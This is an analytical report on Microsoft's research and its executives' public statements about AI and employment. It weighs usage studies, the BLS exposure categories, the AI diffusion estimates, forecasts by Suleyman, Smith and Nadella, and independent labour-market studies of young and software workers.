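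The study's full sample has about 5.5 million sessions, but most are from summer 2025 and are used only to track what users want over time. The main analysis of work activities uses 105,000 conversations from February 2026. Finding information and refining existing content account for almost 60 percent of prompts, and editing text alone accounts for almost a quarter. The study leaves out Copilot's use directly inside documents and inboxes, such as summarizing an email thread in Outlook, so it can't explain why workers in the 66-firm trial spent less time on email.

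Its scores can't safely be compared with the earlier ones because Counts and colleagues define scope inconsistently. In one place they define it as the share of conversations rated "significant" or higher, but with their formula they give the original definition, "moderate" or higher. The stricter definition would produce lower scores from the same conversations.

### The US government's exposure categories

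In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used the score in a guide for people planning their careers. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, using five existing measures. Three are theoretical, including Eloundou's, and two are based on actual use of AI, one from Anthropic's data and one from Microsoft's.

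BLS converts each measure into a percentile rank, then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two based on observed use. An algorithm groups the occupations by these two medians. The median of two numbers is their average, so the Microsoft score determines half of the result for observed use when both measures cover an occupation. Using ranks is sensible because the order of occupations is the most dependable part of the Microsoft study.

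BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, and that low exposure doesn't make a job safe. The theoretical measures are also based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Combining five measures reduces the influence of any one chatbot, but it can't fix weaknesses the measures share, such as treating a job as a set of separate parts.

### What happened to employment in high-scoring jobs?

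The most direct attempt to compare the scores with employment is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. It tracks 38 of the 40 occupations at the top of the July 2025 list from 2019 to 2024. Employment rose by 4.05 percent in these occupations and fell by about 1 percent in the low-scoring ones. Average wages rose by 21.7 percent in the high-scoring group and by about 25 percent in the low-scoring group. US consumer prices rose by roughly as much as wages in the high-scoring group, so that group's average pay hardly grew in real terms.

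The total also combines occupations with very different changes in employment. Employment fell by 51 percent among telemarketers, 33 percent among proofreaders and 9 percent among interpreters, who have the highest score. It rose by 26 percent among management analysts and 29 percent among personal financial advisers. Customer service representatives make up about a third of the group, so the average is a poor measure of most of the other occupations.

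Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure doesn't automatically lead to job loss, and they don't claim that AI caused any of the changes. But at one point they describe the high-scoring occupations as "highly susceptible to automation", an interpretation that Tomlinson and colleagues reject.

The period is a poor test of generative AI's effect on employment. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so more than half of the five years passed before most people had used such a tool. The pandemic also disrupted employment in 2020, especially in jobs that people can't do from home, including many of the low-scoring ones. Employment in the high-scoring group peaked in 2023 and dipped slightly in 2024, but a single year's dip could have many causes. The paper also compares only the two ends of the ranking, without accounting for other differences between the jobs or measuring how much employers in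 each occupation used AI. A better test would follow otherwise similar jobs where employers adopted AI at different times, with data that run well past 2024.

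## What does Microsoft tell the public about AI and jobs, and does the evidence agree?

Microsoft's leaders disagree widely about what AI will do to jobs. In February 2026 the head of its AI division expected AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. In June Microsoft's president expected the change to take 25 years. Employment data so far fit the slower forecast better, but in the US young people are doing worse in the jobs most exposed to AI. Microsoft executives use figures from the company's own think tank, the AI Economy Institute, to support their case.

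### The AI Economy Institute and its fellows

The institute has appointed three groups of outside scholars as fellows since its launch in 2025. The second, from autumn 2025, had 17 members, and the institute has published a book from that group called *Learning Curves*. An earlier book, *Degrees of Change*, is about education.

The third group studies how AI spreads through firms, industries and regions. One fellow is modelling how shortages of computing power and energy limit adoption, and another is studying how spreadsheets affected auditors' wages. Some of the topics could produce results unwelcome to Microsoft. For example, Ilan Strauss's "Unfulfilled Promises?" examines economic limits on the spread of AI.

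The fellows keep their university or research posts, which gives them some independence. But Microsoft chooses the fellows and the themes, and a funder can shape a field by choosing its questions, even without interfering with any results. The roles of fellow and employee can also overlap. Frank Nagle, now Microsoft's Chief AI Economist, is co-leading a project on competition and lock-in among companies that run AI models for customers. Microsoft is one of those companies, but the institute's page, which Microsoft last updated in November 2026, lists him under MIT and doesn't mention his Microsoft job.

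The selection of Bharat Chandar of Stanford is the best evidence that the institute doesn't choose only friendly scholars. Microsoft lists him in the second group of fellows, and he co-wrote the best-known study finding weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. That study first came out in August 2025, before he became a fellow, so it can't show how the institute would treat an unwelcome result from its own research. A follow-up in August 2026 still found the gap.

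### How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

The institute's best-known publications are its AI diffusion reports, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The researchers start with anonymized telemetry from devices that run Microsoft software. Because many people use AI on phones or on other companies' computers, they then adjust for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population.

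These adjustments can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a country has 10 million people of working age, and telemetry shows 600,000 AI users on Windows computers. If Windows runs on half of the country's computers, the estimate doubles to 1.2 million. Adding 600,000 people who use AI only on their phones brings the total to 1.8 million, or 18 percent. If there are really 1.2 million phone-only users, the share is 24 percent, although the telemetry is the same. Comparisons between countries with very different devices therefore deserve more caution than the trend within one country.

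The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day, and doesn't separate work use from personal use.

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 percent, and the US ranked 21st at 31.3 percent. Use was 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South, and the gap had widened. The report was still the latest global edition on the institute's page in November.

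The first US edition, from May 2026, gives estimates for individual counties. These are hard to make because small counties have few users in the data and internet addresses give only a rough location. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that includes information from neighbouring counties, so estimates for small counties are partly inferred from the places around them.

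Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, said that AI use in rural counties is about half that in urban ones. He was speaking on the *Special Edition* episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith pointed out that people in rural areas also trust AI less. Lavista Ferres called that a good hypothesis for the gap but said that nobody yet knows the reason.

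### What the diffusion reports say about software jobs

In its global report, Microsoft also suggests that AI makes software cheaper, so organizations want more of it and hire more people to build it. Programmers uploaded code changes to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, 78 percent more often in early 2026 than a year before. The number of software developers in the US reached a record of about 2.2 million in 2025, up 8.5 percent, and in March 2026 it was about 4 percent higher than a year earlier.

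This can happen, but only if demand grows enough. If AI lets a developer write a program in half the time, firms have to want more than twice as much software before they need more developers. Lavista Ferres said this did not happen in farming, where the amount of land was more or less fixed, so higher productivity meant fewer jobs. He thinks software has no such limit, and notes that earlier advances in programming languages came with more programming jobs.

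The employment figures are consistent with his view but are not a test of it. Developer employment might have grown even faster without AI, and employment among beginners could have fallen while the total rose. The count of code uploads is even weaker evidence, because an AI agent can upload many small changes that nobody needed. The report says it is too early to know the full effect. On the podcast, Lavista Ferres went further and predicted that "majority of the people will become software developers", because anyone who gives a computer instructions in English is in a sense coding. Under a definition that broad, the number of developers is almost certain to rise, whether or not more people earn a living from writing software.

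### What Suleyman, Smith and Nadella said

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the most dramatic forecast, in a Financial Times interview published on 11 February 2026. He expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". Speaking of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within the next 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Eighteen months from the interview is August 2027.

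The press soon turned this into a forecast about jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck", which Suleyman had not said.

AIChief reported that on 8 June Suleyman told Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, that he had said "tasks" and "that does not mean jobs". He is right about his wording, but the clarification was also a retreat, because his examples had become much smaller. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning* quotes him talking about sending an email or putting together a PowerPoint, whereas in February he had meant most of what a lawyer or accountant does at a computer. If AI fully automated that much of an occupation, it would be surprising if the number of jobs stayed the same.

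Two days later, Smith published an essay for Microsoft, *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026). Students had booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies that spring, which he called "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector". He wrote that AI would displace some jobs, create others and change many more, and that a broad transformation over the next quarter century would itself be remarkable. He also accepted that graduates had real problems, including that AI was automating tasks in entry-level jobs.

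The line most often associated with the essay, "Nobody knows for sure, but let's not panic," comes from an interview about it that Smith gave to Axios, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (16 June 2026). He added that the change would unfold "over 25 years, not two-and-a-half", and that entrepreneurs find it easier to raise money if investors expect the change sooner.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more concerned with public opinion. In June, he warned that AI could hollow out industries and said AI companies must earn "social permission". He also warned that the public would not tolerate talk of eliminating jobs, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. The same month, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* that Nadella wanted companies to treat AI agents like employees.

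On 6 October, Suleyman posted on X about an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, that AI would replace only about 5 percent of human work in the next ten years. In eight months, his public message had changed from AI automating most white-collar tasks to AI replacing very little work.

### Which of these statements conflict?

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the claims are about different things. Suleyman's forecast of human-level performance is about what AI can do, and Smith's 25 years is about how long the economy takes to change. Both could be right if, for example, AI can do most of an accountant's tasks next year but accounting firms take decades to reorganize around it.

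Smith's 25-year transition is also compatible with the institute's figures, which show how quickly people start using AI, because he argues that effects on work come well after first use. The two seem to clash because Microsoft, through the institute, describes AI as "reshaping economies faster than any prior technology". Microsoft's trial of M365 Copilot in 66 firms gives Smith some support, since nearly everyone with a licence tried it but many barely used it.

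Suleyman and Smith do disagree, however, about how quickly people will adopt AI. In February Suleyman said that AI will fully automate most of these tasks in 12 to 18 months, which would require people to be using AI for them by then. Smith didn't name Suleyman when he criticized short timelines, but the criticism applies to Suleyman's prediction.

Smith's own argument is mainly historical. No earlier general-purpose technology spread through an economy in just a few years. That is a reasonable starting point, but it may be too cautious, because electricity needed new wiring and factories, while AI runs on devices people already own. Lavista Ferres said on Smith's podcast that adoption "is not difficult" once people have electricity, internet access, digital skills and a model that works in their language.

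None of the three executives gave a number for jobs lost. Smith's "some" fits almost any outcome. Nadella's remark about permission concerns how AI companies should behave, and a company could win the public's trust and still employ fewer people.

Smith gave the most practical advice, which was to list the tasks in one's job and sort them into those AI can do, those a person can do with AI, and those only a person can do. He says someone whose tasks nearly all fall in the first group should consider a different kind of job. He suggests that students build expertise in a subject they love and learn to use AI alongside it. This advice is sensible for an individual but doesn't help if employers stop hiring beginners. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) complained that he announced no policy changes.

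### What Acemoglu's 5 percent measures

Acemoglu's figure comes from his July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. He estimates that AI could technically automate about 20 percent of work, but that slow adoption by companies will limit this to about 5 percent within ten years. He admits that this is only an estimate, according to Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026).

The numbers closely match those in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which shows one way to arrive at such a figure. He started with an estimate that about 20 percent of US work tasks, weighted by pay, were exposed to AI. He then assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent, or just under 5 percent.

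The 5 percent figure is a share of work and doesn't mean that 5 percent of workers will lose their jobs. Employers might cut no jobs if AI took over 5 percent of everyone's tasks, but many people could lose their jobs if it took over all the tasks in a few occupations. Both inputs are also uncertain, because the 20 percent comes from judgements made in 2023, when AI was far less capable, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, not of chatbots or agents.

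Suleyman's February forecast is hard to reconcile with the estimate he now cites. If professional work at a computer makes up 30 percent of all work, automating just over half of it would mean automating more than 15 percent of all work within 18 months, about three times what Acemoglu expects in ten years. The forecast would fit Acemoglu's figures only as a claim about what AI could do, which Acemoglu puts at 20 percent, and not as a claim about what companies will actually do.

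In his essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu criticizes technology companies for their obsession with automation and warns that it could increase unemployment and inequality. He wants AI that complements workers, such as a tool that helps teachers predict where students will struggle. His proposals include a tax on digital advertising and equal tax rates for labour and capital.

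### Microsoft's own staff

Microsoft announced two large rounds of layoffs in 2025, about 6,000 people in May and about 9,000 in July. It described them as organizational changes, partly to reduce layers of management. In July 2026 it cut roughly 4,800 more jobs. Its annual reports show revenue growing much faster than its workforce:

| Year to June | Revenue | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $198 billion | 221,000 |
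| 2023 | $212 billion | 221,000 |
| 2024 | $245 billion | 228,000 |
| 2025 | $282 billion | 228,000 |

Over those three years revenue rose by 42 percent and the number of employees by 3 percent. AI doing the work of people Microsoft would otherwise have hired is only one possible explanation. Microsoft had added about 40,000 employees in the year to June 2022, so it had reason to slow its hiring. Much of its growth since then has come from cloud computing, where revenue depends more on data centres than on staff. It also announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, before it sold any AI assistant for office work. The workforce figures include thousands of people who joined when Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023, so they don't show hiring alone.

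AI can also contribute to job losses without automating anyone's work, as when a company lays off a programmer to pay for a data centre. In his essay, Smith mentions "corporate pressure to reduce headcount to help pay for AI's enormous capital expenditures". He was writing about the technology sector in general, a month before Microsoft's latest cuts.

Microsoft hasn't published what the departing workers did or whether AI does that work now, so its figures can't show that AI replaced them. The figures don't rule it out either, and Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, has said that AI brought significant savings in the company's service department.

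Industry-wide counts have the same problem. UC Today's *Microsoft’s President Has a Message for Graduates Anxious About AI* (2026) reports that US technology companies had announced more than 123,000 job cuts in 2026 by June, 66 percent more than in the same period of 2025, and that AI was the reason employers gave most often. Those reasons are weak evidence that AI replaced workers, because an employer may prefer to talk about AI than about falling sales or hiring too many people, and "AI" can mean either automation or the cost of investing in AI.

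### What independent studies find

Better evidence comes from studies that compare workers who are more and less affected by AI. One of the most careful is a Danish study that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard published in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and updated in 2026. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version, they found no significant effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

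This supports Smith's view that effects on employment lag well behind use, and it counts against any reading of Suleyman's forecast in which job losses soon follow AI use. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots, so the 2025 results can't show how agents will affect employment.

The US evidence is less comforting. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, which employers can create just by hiring fewer beginners. It doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs.

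The same researchers' 2025 study helps explain how Microsoft can report record numbers of software developers while graduates struggle to find work. Using payroll records, they found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers kept growing. Lavista Ferres may therefore be right about the total number of developers and still give beginners a misleading picture. The finding fits Smith's remark about entry-level tasks and makes his advice to graduates look rather inadequate.

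Whether AI caused the gap is still uncertain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In 2025, Chandar and his co-authors tried to account for this by comparing young workers at the same firm whose jobs were more or less exposed to AI. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm equally, but not of a shock to one kind of job, such as a general fall in demand for junior programmers.

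Newer studies from other countries have mixed results. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, though it saw no clear fall in total employment. This is similar to the American pattern. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline has another cause.
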